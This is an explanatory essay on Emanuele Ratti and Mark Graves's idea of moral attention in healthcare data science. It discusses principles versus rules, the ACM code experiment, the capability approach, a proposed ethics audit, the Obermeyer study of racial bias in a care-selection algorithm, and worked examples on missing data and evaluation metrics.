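# Emanuele Ratti and Mark Graves on moral attention in healthcare data science

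## Why Ratti and Graves reject ethics as compliance

In *Cultivating Moral Attention* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2021), the philosopher Emanuele Ratti and the data scientist Mark Graves argue that responsible data science takes more than following the right instructions. Someone also has to notice when a routine technical choice affects what other people are able to do and be. They call this ability moral attention, and think data scientists learn it the way they learn to code, by practising.

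Data science is collecting, cleaning, modelling and interpreting data to support decisions. It includes training machine-learning systems, so its ethics overlaps with the ethics of AI, and most of that field has relied on principles. A principle is a general ethical consideration, such as fairness, which people must weigh against others in each case. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) name five that have dominated the debate: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and know who is accountable for it). The approach borrows from medical ethics. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) traces it to the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects.

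Ratti and Graves draw instead on virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and starts from character. A virtue is a stable, reliable and reasoned disposition to act well, which people acquire through practice. An honest person, for example, tells the truth dependably and knows why it matters. Ratti and Graves therefore ask how someone becomes a good data scientist, rather than starting, as other theories do, from what a data scientist should do in a given situation.

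### From what to how

Morley and colleagues call principles the "what" of AI ethics and practices the "how". Principles can be hard to put into practice. Suppose a team building a model to assess loan applications agrees that the model should be fair. While cleaning the data, they find that many applicants, especially seasonal workers, left the question about monthly income blank. The team can quickly delete the incomplete records, but then the model learns little about seasonal workers. They can fill the blanks with the average income, but this misdescribes people whose income swings. They can go back and ask the applicants, but then they will miss the deadline. Their agreement that the model should be fair does not settle whether fairness means handling every blank in the same way or making sure the model errs no more often for seasonal workers than for anyone else.

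The difficulty has lasted. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies, up to August 2025, of how people in companies practise responsible AI. More than 100 of the studies found the available policies, guidelines and tools too abstract to apply to real development. Other practices did improve over those years, as companies increasingly wrote internal policies and fairness testing went from the project of a few enthusiasts to an established procedure in many teams. Lack of awareness of the principles no longer seems to be the main problem. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, who widely recognised transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, although few had any formal education in ethics.

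### Trump cards and weights

Ratti and Graves centre their argument on a distinction between rules and principles, which the philosophers Matt Zwolinski and David Schmidtz drew in a 2013 essay on environmental virtue ethics. A rule works like a trump card, so once people know that it applies and forbids an action, "that settles it". "Delete every record with a blank income field" is a rule. Principles work like weights that somebody has to judge against each other. For example, fairness counts in favour of chasing up the missing incomes, and the deadline counts against it. Zwolinski and Schmidtz add that rules are comforting because they have "the feel of relieving us of moral responsibility", whereas people who act on principles can have no doubt that the judgement was their own.

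Compliance means acting as the rules require, whether or not one understands why. The case against an ethics of compliance then goes as follows:

1. Principles are too general to guide the daily work of data scientists.
2. The usual remedy is to make the principles more precise and to say exactly where in the work they apply.
3. A principle that is precise enough becomes a rule.
4. People can follow rules mindlessly, and no list of rules covers every case.
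5. Data scientists therefore need abilities of judgment.

The opening premise is the best supported, and it is narrower than it may seem. Ratti and Graves grant that principles have worked for governance and regulation. Their complaint is about the daily routine, and the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed support it. Their description of the usual remedy, which they credit to the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, is also fair. It fits the work of Morley and colleagues, who set out to build a typology of tools to help developers apply ethics at each stage of a machine-learning project.

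The step from precise principles to rules is weaker, because a principle can be precise without overriding every other consideration. "Count it against a cleaning step if it removes a larger share of seasonal workers than of other applicants" names the operation, the group and the quantity, but leaves the team free to decide that something else matters more. "Never deceive anyone" is far more general, yet it overrides all other considerations. Fairness checklists are as close to rules as AI ethics usually comes, but a 2024 study reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers reworked the items to suit their own projects. Ratti and Graves can safely make the narrower claim that a remedy turns principles into rules when it aims to spare data scientists the deliberation. Their own wording suggests this reading, since the remedy they object to is meant to guide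 data scientists "at every step of the way".

People can follow rules mindlessly. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they had picked to justify their model. Ratti and Graves borrow another worry from Kelly's *Professional Ethics* (2018). A legalistic reading of rules encourages people to look for loopholes, the rule-makers respond with more complicated rules, and practitioners come to experience ethics as something outsiders impose on their work.

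But more detailed instruction does not always make matters worse. *Ethics as a service* (2021) blames box-ticking partly on tools that diagnose a problem without prescribing what to do about it. If so, more precision would help. In some tasks, the engineer's understanding also hardly matters to the person affected. Encryption protects a borrower's file whether or not the engineer has reflected on privacy. A reviewer of the 2021 paper objected that someone who follows a rule still takes responsibility for carrying it out. Ratti and Graves agree, but reply that there is a lot for which that person does not take responsibility.

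Ratti and Graves give two reasons why rules will always be inadequate. Principles have conflicting interpretations, so it is unclear who gets to decide which one becomes the rule, and there are too many possible situations to list. The second reason seems right, though it shows only that rules are insufficient. The first also counts in favor of rules. If fairness has conflicting interpretations, leaving the matter to judgment means that each data scientist picks one, perhaps without telling anybody, while a written rule at least lets outsiders see the choice and contest it. However, Ratti and Graves do not want data scientists to settle such matters alone, and they call for deliberation with the people a system affects.

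Ratti and Graves's argument holds against the mechanical use of principles, but not against principles themselves, and they more or less agree. They write that applying principles effectively takes skill in dealing with moral issues and can hardly be done mindlessly. In a footnote, they add that they do not want to abandon compliance, only to deny that it is all that matters. In their own healthcare examples, they appeal to autonomy and non-maleficence, two of the standard principles. The paper's sharper statements, such as that their approach "is not principled", are best read with these concessions in mind.

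### The experiment on the ACM code

Ratti and Graves also hold that principles and rules do little by themselves to improve behaviour. They cite Kelly's book and one experiment in support. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

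McNamara and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 29 students and 49 professionals, was told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The control group, of 34 students and 56 professionals, was told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 vignettes, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted to an online forum or on an earlier study of corporate codes, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the vignettes, for students or for professionals. The result held when the researchers left out the students who had barely looked at the background material.

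The experiment bears on principles as well as rules. When the ACM revised its code, it replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles", and according to an article in Communications of the ACM, people should use these principles to guide decisions in varying situations, not follow them unthinkingly. McNamara and colleagues therefore showed developers a list of principles to weigh, and it had no measurable effect on them.

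It is unclear how much follows from that result, because the control group had also heard that ethics was central to the company. The experiment therefore compares the code of ethics with a general reminder, not with no reminder at all. Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. In one, modelled on an engineer who took home his employer's self-driving car software, 27 of the 29 students given the code of ethics chose to stay late at the office instead of copying data to a personal drive, as did 32 of the 34 without it.

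On other vignettes the samples may have been too small to show an effect. In the vignette on collecting user data, 52% of the students who had the code chose the second option, compared with 35% of those who did not, and the difference among professionals was in the same direction (59% compared with 46%). This is one vignette picked out of 11, and chance could easily produce such a gap, but the experiment could also have missed a real effect of that size. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the sample size as a limitation, and also that they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. They cite six earlier studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect. A single reading of a code also cannot show what years of professional training in the same principles would do.

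Another finding fits Ratti and Graves's view better. Nineteen of the students mentioned the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 said they would write test-evading software, and the students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to be willing (p = 0.013). Perhaps remembering a real case influences people more than a list of principles does. But knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and the students who followed the story may already have cared more about such issues.

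### What principles are for

In NC State's 2018 announcement of the results, Murphy-Hill still called maintaining the ACM's code "an admirable thing for ACM to do". A code has uses that a questionnaire about vignettes cannot measure. Communications of the ACM lists several for the 1992 version, which teachers used to instruct students, the public could use to judge professionals, and which helped with legal issues. The ACM (2018) describes the code as a basis for remediation when violations occur. This is the strongest argument that defenders of principles have. An applicant whom the loan model turns down cannot inspect the character of the people who cleaned the data, but she can hold the lender to a published standard and go to court if legislators have written that standard into law.

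Law also changes what happens inside companies. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, European practitioners were consistently more aware of these issues, often because of the EU's data protection regulation. Practitioners in several countries used the threat of regulation to get money and staff for ethical work. But Deng and colleagues also warn about "symbolic compliance", where a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy the regulator and goes on as before. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) similarly warns about firms that publish an ethics statement in place of real accountability. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) goes further and finds little evidence that framework documents have improved the design of AI systems, although its source dates from 2019, before most of the changes that Deng and colleagues record.

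Ratti has since come to the defence of principles himself. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* he separates three kinds of work:

- **Ethics and AI** compares what a system does, and what it is for, with commitments that society already has. It can treat the inside of the system as a black box. Most principle-based ethics belongs here.
- **Ethics in AI** changes the inside, for instance the training data or the metrics, so that the system reflects a given commitment.
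- **Ethics of AI** studies how AI systems and the shared practices around them, such as medicine or education, shape each other.

Ratti uses this to answer critics such as Luke Munn, who argued in 2023 that AI principles are too abstract to mean anything and that ignoring them has no consequences. Ratti thinks some of these complaints come from expecting ethics and AI to do the job of ethics in AI. In his view, critics who object that principles give too little information to follow have mistaken them for rules. Principles resemble a constitution, which sets a general direction and leaves each community to work out its own standards. Ratti's reply relies mainly on the 2021 distinction between trump cards and weights, which he now uses to defend the approach that the earlier paper criticised.

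The reply is fair to principles themselves but less convincing about how organisations use them. Courts and legislatures back a constitution, and *Ethics as a service* cites medical and research ethics as fields where people turned abstract principles into practice. The corresponding institutions in AI are patchy. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues read, more than 120 mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. When a firm presents its principles as an account of how it builds its products, it is fair to check those principles against the products.

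Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, doubt that there is a single gap between principles and practice to close. They interviewed 14 people involved in designing and governing AI systems against human trafficking, a field where everyone has an ethical purpose. What the interviewees recognised as an ethical problem depended on their profession and institution. For example, some of the features that developers use as signs of trafficking in escort advertisements also occur in advertisements for consensual sex work, yet choosing such a feature can seem purely technical. People don't weigh principles or look up rules when a choice seems purely technical to them. This supports Ratti and Graves's view that the ability to notice ethical problems comes first. It also makes their task harder, because if institutions shape what people notice, training individuals may not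 be enough to change it.

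## What moral attention is and what it looks for

Ratti and Graves define moral attention as the ability to recognise the ethical relevance of a situation by imagining how one's own actions will affect what other people do and think. In the loan example, the team is about to delete every application with a blank income field. A data scientist with moral attention imagines how this could later affect a seasonal worker. The model, trained on hardly any applicants like her, may turn her down, or she may hear that it turns down people like her and never apply. The data scientist has now recognised that the deletion is an ethical matter as well as data cleaning, but has not yet decided what to do.

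The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe how people develop good character. Moral attention is one of seven practices Vallor names. Bezuidenhout and Ratti (2020), in *What does it mean to embed ethics in data science?*, quote Vallor's definition, which is about discerning "those features of a particular situation that are most salient" for ethical judgment. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, retells Vallor's simplest example, a hungry coyote stalking a toddler. Anyone who sees this understands the danger and wants to act. Most situations are less clear. A stranger studying a map, for example, may be lost or may just be planning a route.

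The coyote example also shows how Ratti and Graves changed the idea. Vallor's moral attention covers anything in the surroundings that matters morally, including a danger the onlooker did nothing to cause, while Ratti and Graves ask data scientists to look at the effects of their own actions. This suits people who rarely meet those their work affects and have to imagine what they cannot see. It also fits with microethics, an approach from medicine that deals with the small daily decisions of a practice. Bezuidenhout and Ratti describe a doctor who says "condition" instead of "disease", which may lead the patient to think of her illness less dramatically.

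Bezuidenhout and Ratti also wanted data scientists to attend to the goal of a system and the assumptions behind their own choices, which the narrower definition leaves out. A team that treats accuracy and efficiency as neutral aims has taken a moral position, and it may not notice this by imagining the effects on other people.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Vallor lists prudential judgment as a separate practice, the ability to choose well among the available means to a good end. In the loan team, someone uses moral attention to notice that the deletion matters to seasonal workers, and judgment to decide whether it matters enough to miss the deadline. Practical wisdom is broader than either, because it is the ability to act well given the particulars of each case, and most virtue theorists think it unifies the other virtues. Compliance needs none of these, since a team member can follow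 the company's rule on blank fields without thinking about seasonal workers.

Vallor does not sharply separate attention from judgment. By Gorichanaz's account, people at their best see that a feature matters, why it matters and what to do about it. Ratti and Graves limit moral attention mainly to noticing, so they do not call it a full virtue. A virtue enables someone to reason, choose and act well, whereas moral attention "may not be effective in choosing and acting, but only in reasoning". It otherwise resembles a virtue in that it can be reliable and part of a person's character, and people acquire it in the same way.

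Ratti and his co-authors have not always given moral attention the same label. In *Microethics for healthcare data science*, a companion article of the same year, Graves and Ratti (2021) call it a virtue. Ratti's later work with the philosopher Avigail Ferdman uses weaker terms. In *What Do We Teach to Engineering Students*, Ferdman and Ratti (2024) describe it as a "perspectival sensibility", an educated way of seeing things from a certain perspective, and in a short joint statement they call it a "proto-virtue". The reason for hesitating to call it a virtue also changed, from the concern in 2021 that noticing might not lead to action to the concern in 2024 that a few ethics classes are too short to form a virtue.

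The 2021 paper's caution seems right. Someone who designs a loan website to trick customers into buying expensive insurance has to imagine accurately how each screen will shape what they do and think, and she may know that this is bad for them. She would meet the definition of moral attention, but it would be odd to call her virtuous for it.

### Do the other virtues depend on it?

Ratti and Graves argue that the other virtues cannot function well without moral attention. People exercise justice, for example, only where they see that a situation calls for it, and seeing this takes moral attention. Someone who regards deleting records as housekeeping may be scrupulously fair in the rest of his life, but he will never apply that fairness to the deletions. Ratti and Graves conclude that data scientists should start their ethical training with moral attention.

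Suppose, however, that a colleague always checks which applicants a deletion would remove, out of a habit her first manager instilled. She finds that it would remove most of the seasonal workers and keeps their records, without ever thinking about how a refused loan affects anyone. The workers are as well off as if she had thought about it, so a good habit or rule can produce the right action without moral attention. Ratti and Graves can accept this, because their claim is about virtues, and they follow the philosopher Julia Annas in holding that mindless routine is not virtue. But the claim then matters less to anyone who mainly wants fairer loan models.

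If the team fills the blanks with the average income instead of deleting people's records, her habitual check finds no problem, but the model still misdescribes the seasonal workers. A colleague who understood what the check was for would be more likely to notice.

People with thoroughly good habits are a harder case for the argument. An honest accountant does not stop to imagine how a false figure would affect the shareholders, because it never occurs to her to enter one. If moral attention always involves imagining, as in the 2021 definition, she is honest without it and the argument fails. Vallor's wording fits her better, because she is sensitive to what matters and would react at once if her boss asked her to change a figure. The argument works if moral attention includes this kind of trained perception. Ratti and Graves would probably agree that it does, since they quote Annas's comparison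 of virtue with the mastery of pianists and athletes.

Even then, moral attention need not come first in training. Even if virtues need attention to work, they may not need it to develop. Ratti and Graves quote Aristotle's remark that we learn a craft by doing what we will have to do once we have learned it. A trainee might run fairness checks because her supervisor tells her to, and only later see their point. The reviewer of Vallor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the seven practices as either parts of the virtues or necessary to their development, and Gorichanaz adds that the practices reinforce each other. If so, attention and justice may well develop together.

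### What people are able to do and be

Ratti and Graves understand ethics as being about how people ought to live and what they take a good life to be. People carry out their plans through patterns of action, so a technical choice that shapes those patterns is ethically relevant. This criterion is far too broad, because almost any act affects someone, and a data scientist who tried to think through every effect could not finish even routine tasks such as cleaning a file.

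To narrow the field, Ratti and Graves use the capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen proposed in the 1980s as a way to compare the quality of people's lives, and which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed further. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person chooses it. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) explain the difference with the standard example of fasting and starving. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, so their functionings are the same in this respect. But the person who fasts could eat, which makes her life very different.

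Whether owning something useful gives a person a capability depends on their circumstances. In the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, a bicycle makes it much easier to meet other people, which expands the capability that Nussbaum calls affiliation. It does very little in the desert. These circumstances are called conversion factors, and they can be personal (being able to ride), social (norms about what girls may do) or environmental (the climate). Graves and Ratti call the bicycle a conversion factor, whereas the 2025 paper treats it as a technology that needs conversion factors to be useful. The later version is clearer because it separates what a project provides from what people must already have to benefit from it.

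Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation
- living with concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment

In the abstract of the 2021 paper, Ratti and Graves define a technical act as ethically relevant when it affects one or more of these capabilities in data subjects, the people whom the data describe or whom the resulting system affects. Later in the paper they make the weaker claim that the list picks out "what is crucial within what is ethically relevant". Suppose a data scientist looks up an ex-partner's loan application out of curiosity and does nothing with it. The ex-partner can still do and be everything she could before, yet he has wronged her. Under the definition in the abstract, his snooping seems to have no ethical relevance. The weaker claim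 is better because it allows that the snooping could be ethically relevant.

For healthcare, the entry on bodily health needs more detail. Nussbaum describes it as being able to have good health, adequate food and adequate shelter. Ratti and Graves think this says too little about freedom, and they prefer the work of Jennifer Prah Ruger, who in 2010 divided health capability into health functioning, the actual outcome, and health agency, a person's ability to achieve the health goals they value. A man whose daughter manages all of his diabetes care may be in good health but have little health agency. Ruger's conversion factors include personal ones, such as health knowledge and skill in seeking care, and external ones, such as social networks, money and access to services. Data scientists can hardly observe the personal factors, but they can often infer the external ones from a data set.

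In 2025, Ratti and Graves defined health capability as "the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in health-related matters". This definition keeps agency but drops health outcomes. A system that harms babies' health is bad even though babies have no opportunity to exercise such responsibility.

### Who chose the list?

Critics have accused Nussbaum of paternalism because her list sets out, on everyone's behalf, what a decent life has to include. The usual defence is that governments should secure the opportunities and leave people free to use them or not. For example, they should make sure that a person who fasts is able to eat, without forcing her to.

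Ratti and Graves compare their use of capabilities with that of two 2020 papers on value-sensitive design, an approach that builds ethical values into technology. Cenci and Cawthorne worry that in practice the values of the most powerful party prevail. They want the people affected to work out together what matters, as Sen's version of the capability approach suggests, and they criticise Nussbaum's list of capabilities as "expert-led" and "over-specified". Jacobs worries instead that value-sensitive design has too few ethical commitments of its own, so she adopts Nussbaum's list and the demand that everyone reach a threshold level of each capability.

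Ratti and Graves say that their use of the list is "immune to all these shortcomings". They use it only as a heuristic for finding the choices that deserve a closer look. They take no position on Nussbaum's argument from human dignity and set no threshold. Data scientists, and later the people affected, must decide whether a given effect is good or bad.

This mostly answers the charge of paternalism. A data scientist who asks whether a deletion could affect someone's health or friendships is not imposing a way of life on anybody. But choosing a list is already a value judgment. Ratti and Graves rely on the ten capabilities because they are "all moral entitlements", a moral claim they cannot support while staying neutral about Nussbaum's reasons for it. A list also steers people towards the problems it names. Deliberation only partly corrects this, because the people affected will not get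 to discuss what the data scientists overlooked. As Ratti and Graves point out, these people often cannot see the small technical choices and depend on data scientists to raise them.

Ferdman and Ratti teach moral attention with the four principles of biomedical ethics because students without philosophical training grasp them easily. They also mention lists of values from value-sensitive design as an option. This supports the claim that Nussbaum's list is a tool that can be replaced with another, and trying more than one list would help.

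### The 2025 paper and its audit

By 2025 Ratti and Graves had largely given up this neutrality. They now write that an AI tool is "ethically controversial" when it affects capabilities negatively. They mean this as soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires. They accept Nussbaum's view that restricting a central capability can violate human dignity, and they report without objection her view that there should be no trade-offs among the ten central capabilities. They do not think every new capability is good, and give the capability to become a hitman as a counterexample. Their 2021 reply to the charge of paternalism does not cover this position. Now that the list helps decide which effects are bad, it matters a great deal who wrote it and why. The threshold matters again too, and they admit that it is unclear where Nussbaum's lies.

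In return, Ratti and Graves get a more precise question to ask: which conversion factors do developers assume that people have? Their main example is a commercial algorithm for finding patients who need extra care, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. US health systems apply algorithms of this type to roughly 200 million people. The algorithm used healthcare spending as a proxy for need. People who cannot get to a doctor cost little, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. In effect, the developers had assumed that everyone had the same access to healthcare.

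Ratti and Graves build an ethics-based audit around this question, for companies to run internally. They find the existing audits unsatisfactory. It is hard to say what an auditor would have to point to in a piece of software to show that it contains a principle such as autonomy. Fairness metrics are easier to apply, but some of them are incompatible, and a team can simply pick the most convenient. In their own version, someone first works out which capability the tool should expand and which conversion factors people need for that. The audit then has four steps:

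1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, from defining the problem onwards.
2. Software flags the passages that bear on conversion factors, using terms that an internal auditor has chosen with other experts.
3. Internal auditors, who should be ethicists or social scientists, compare those passages with what people need in order to benefit.
4. The auditors and developers discuss the results, for instance in a workshop, and look for ways to improve the design.

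Ratti and Graves illustrate the audit with an imaginary company that delivers customised meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to select patients from their electronic health records. Blood sugar is an obvious criterion, but adults decide for themselves what they eat, so the company should also consider motivation and other factors in health agency. People without transport to places with nutritious food are good candidates. But if the company assumes that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, its meals may be useless to people who are homeless or in insecure housing.

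Similar assumptions can enter at later stages. Clean records are the easiest to use, but leaving out the messy ones may exclude patients from underserved areas. A patient with missing test results may have no way to get to the clinic, may be ignoring medical advice, or may be checking her blood sugar carefully at home without reporting it. If the developers compress many variables into a few, they may lose information about access to healthcare, which depends on many things.

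Testing the model involves trade-offs. The company has to compare the meals with cheaper options, such as giving people only nutritional information. It should count the money it spends on patients who do not benefit and the extra healthcare costs of patients who would have benefited but whom the tool did not select. A minimum standard, such as one nutritious meal a day for everyone, would make the problem more manageable. In the workshop, the auditors might point out that measuring success by glucose tests that patients do themselves assumes health knowledge that few people have.

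The case is imaginary, so although it illustrates questions an auditor could ask, it can't establish that the audit would find more than a fairness audit or a sensible project manager would. Nearly all of the analysis relies on the conversion factors. For simplicity, Ratti and Graves consider only health, so the case makes almost no use of the rest of Nussbaum's list and never tests the ban on trade-offs between capabilities.

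The audit also doesn't settle the hardest choices. Once the company learns that homeless patients cannot store its meals, it could deliver food that needs no freezer or stop selecting homeless patients because they benefit less. None of the four steps requires anyone to ask the patients, who presumably have a view on this.

The software in the second step can only flag what somebody has written down, so a person still has to notice an assumption first. A developer who has always owned a freezer, for example, is unlikely to record the assumption that everyone has one.

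## Moral attention applied to health records

The best-documented case in the 2021 paper, mentioned in a footnote, is a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, who studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had access to its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get.

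They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicted her total medical costs for the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

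At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

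A routine check would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median). But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients, so the more accurately the algorithm predicted costs, the more it underrated Black patients' needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes of the cost gap, such as poor transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

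Data scientists call the outcome that a model learns to predict its label, and the inputs its features. Ratti and Graves blame the choice of "certain features" for the harm, but the study blames the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
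|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A data scientist who thought hard about every feature could therefore have missed the problem unless she also asked what a low bill means for someone who cannot get to a doctor.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer planned to build such improvements into a later version.

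In October 2019, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, two New York state departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the study. When the study was released, UnitedHealth welcomed its finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the charge of bias. The company added that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most in choosing whom to enrol. The study gives this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. Senator Ron Wyden cited the case at a 2024 hearing on AI in healthcare,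 according to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

### The scanned records

Ratti and Graves's main example is a hypothetical project on electronic health records, the digital files of patients' care, which contain structured fields, notes and sometimes scanned documents. A team wants to extract social factors, such as transport and social support, from the records of patients with diabetes or heart disease. A health system could use these factors to predict who will need help, and perhaps to offer it. Ratti and Graves concentrate on the stage where the team explores and prepares the data. They think ethicists have largely ignored this stage, probably because it looks purely technical once a team has acquired its data fairly and lawfully.

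The team finds that 80% of the data export cleanly. The other 20% are scans or faxes that need text-recognition software, which may take a lot of time. The scans may come mostly from small clinics in underserved neighbourhoods, where patients' circumstances could be very different, so starting with the 80% could miss those differences even though it seems sensible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a health system has 10,000 patients, 8,000 with clean records and 2,000 with scanned ones. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second lack transport, that is 800 people in each. A team that skips the scans will miss 800 of the 1,600 people affected and find a rate of 10% instead of 16%. If the health system uses that rate to budget for lifts to the clinic, it will plan for 1,000 patients instead of 1,600.

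The team could correct the rate with little work. A random sample of 200 scanned records would estimate the 40% figure to within about seven percentage points, and would probably be enough to meet Ratti and Graves's explicit demand for "at least understanding" these records. But the health system couldn't use a sample to identify all the patients who need a lift. Ratti and Graves worry that people left out of the data become invisible to those who plan their care, and to prevent that, the team has to process all the scans.

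### Patients with few glucose tests

Statisticians, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, sort missing data by what makes a value go missing:

- Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patients, for instance because a laboratory dropped a tray of samples. The team loses some precision, but the remaining results are still representative.
- Data are *missing at random*, despite the name, if the gaps do depend on the patients but only through things the team has recorded. Suppose one insurer pays for fewer tests. If patients of the same insurer have similar blood sugar whether or not they took the test, the team can correct for the gaps by taking the insurer into account.
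- Data are *missing not at random* if, even among patients who look alike in the records, the gaps depend on the missing values themselves. Patients who have been eating badly may put off a test because they fear the result.

Ratti and Graves apply these terms to a study of whether better access to nutritious food helps patients with diabetes. The obvious participants are patients who regularly have their blood sugar tested, since their results would show any change. But people with little money or no transport may have few tests, and may lack nutritious food for the same reasons. The study would then leave out the people who stand to gain most.

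Ratti and Graves suggest that the team can tell which kind of missing data it has by comparing patients who have few tests with patients who have many. If the two groups have similar health, access to care and economic circumstances, they say, the team can conclude that the data are missing at random. This doesn't follow. Two women may have the same insurer, income and postcode, and one of them may skip her tests because she knows her blood sugar is high. Their records look alike because the result that would distinguish them is missing. Observed data can show that results are not missing completely at random, but they cannot rule out that results are missing not at random. To find out, the team would have to collect new data, for instance by testing a random sample of the patients with few results. Otherwise, it can report how its conclusions would change if the missing results were worse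 than expected.

Ratti and Graves recognize part of this when they write that the decision needs knowledge of healthcare and "has no purely statistical solution". Such knowledge can make the team's assumption more plausible, but it remains an assumption.

Ratti and Graves also say that results missing because of poor access to nutritious food would be missing not at random, but that depends on what the team has recorded. Suppose patients who live far from a good grocery shop have both higher blood sugar and fewer tests. If the team has no data on shops, the missing results are worse than the recorded results of otherwise similar patients. Ratti and Graves suggest measuring the distance to the nearest shop with plenty of fresh food. If that distance fully explains the link between high blood sugar and missing tests, the results are missing at random and the team can correct for them. In practice,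 it will probably explain only part of the link.

This correction supports Ratti and Graves's argument. Data scientists who think about conversion factors will know better which variables to collect, and the right variable can make an intractable gap manageable. But even a perfect correction only repairs the estimate. If the programme requires regular tests to join, patients with few tests still do not get the food.

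Similar choices come up when the team prepares the data. Teams often sort body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, into bands, and a single set of bands can hide differences between groups. Ratti and Graves note that bands adjusted for sex and ethnicity can predict diabetes and heart disease better, and so help more people get suitable treatment. Software that searches interview notes only for what patients mention will also miss the reasons they leave things out. A patient may never mention friends or family in a long interview because she has nobody to rely on, because she is too embarrassed to say so, or because no one asked.

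### False alarms and missed cases

In the companion article, Graves and Ratti follow the project to the stage where the team tests its model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients are ill and 9,000 are healthy. The model flags 900 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 450 of the healthy ones.

| Measure | What it tells the team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the model flags | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |
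| Precision | Share of flagged patients who are ill | 900 of 1,350 = 67% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the model does not flag | 8,550 of 9,000 = 95% |

Graves and Ratti point out that a model for a disease that affects one person in 100,000 can be 99.999% accurate without finding a single case, so simple accuracy would be an inadequate measure.

Precision and specificity both improve when the model raises fewer false alarms, though a precision of 67% sounds much worse than a specificity of 95%. Graves and Ratti say that data scientists trained in information retrieval tend to look at precision and those trained in biostatistics at specificity, and that there is no established technical reason to prefer either. This is slightly too strong, since they themselves note that precision suits a search for a few documents among millions, whereas specificity suits identifying healthy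 people when a disease is common. Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If only 100 of the 10,000 patients were ill, a model with the same recall and specificity would flag 90 ill patients and 495 healthy ones, and its precision would fall to 15%. Someone who has just tested positive needs to know the precision, because it is the probability that she is ill.

The choice between the two measures also matters less than Graves and Ratti suggest. If two models find the same number of ill patients in the same population, the one with fewer false alarms is better on both measures. It is harder to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more case. Suppose the team can lower the model's threshold to find 50 more ill patients, but this would also produce 500 more false alarms. Doing so treats a missed case as at least ten times as bad as a false alarm. The team can use statistics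 to calculate this ratio, but not to decide whether it is a good one.

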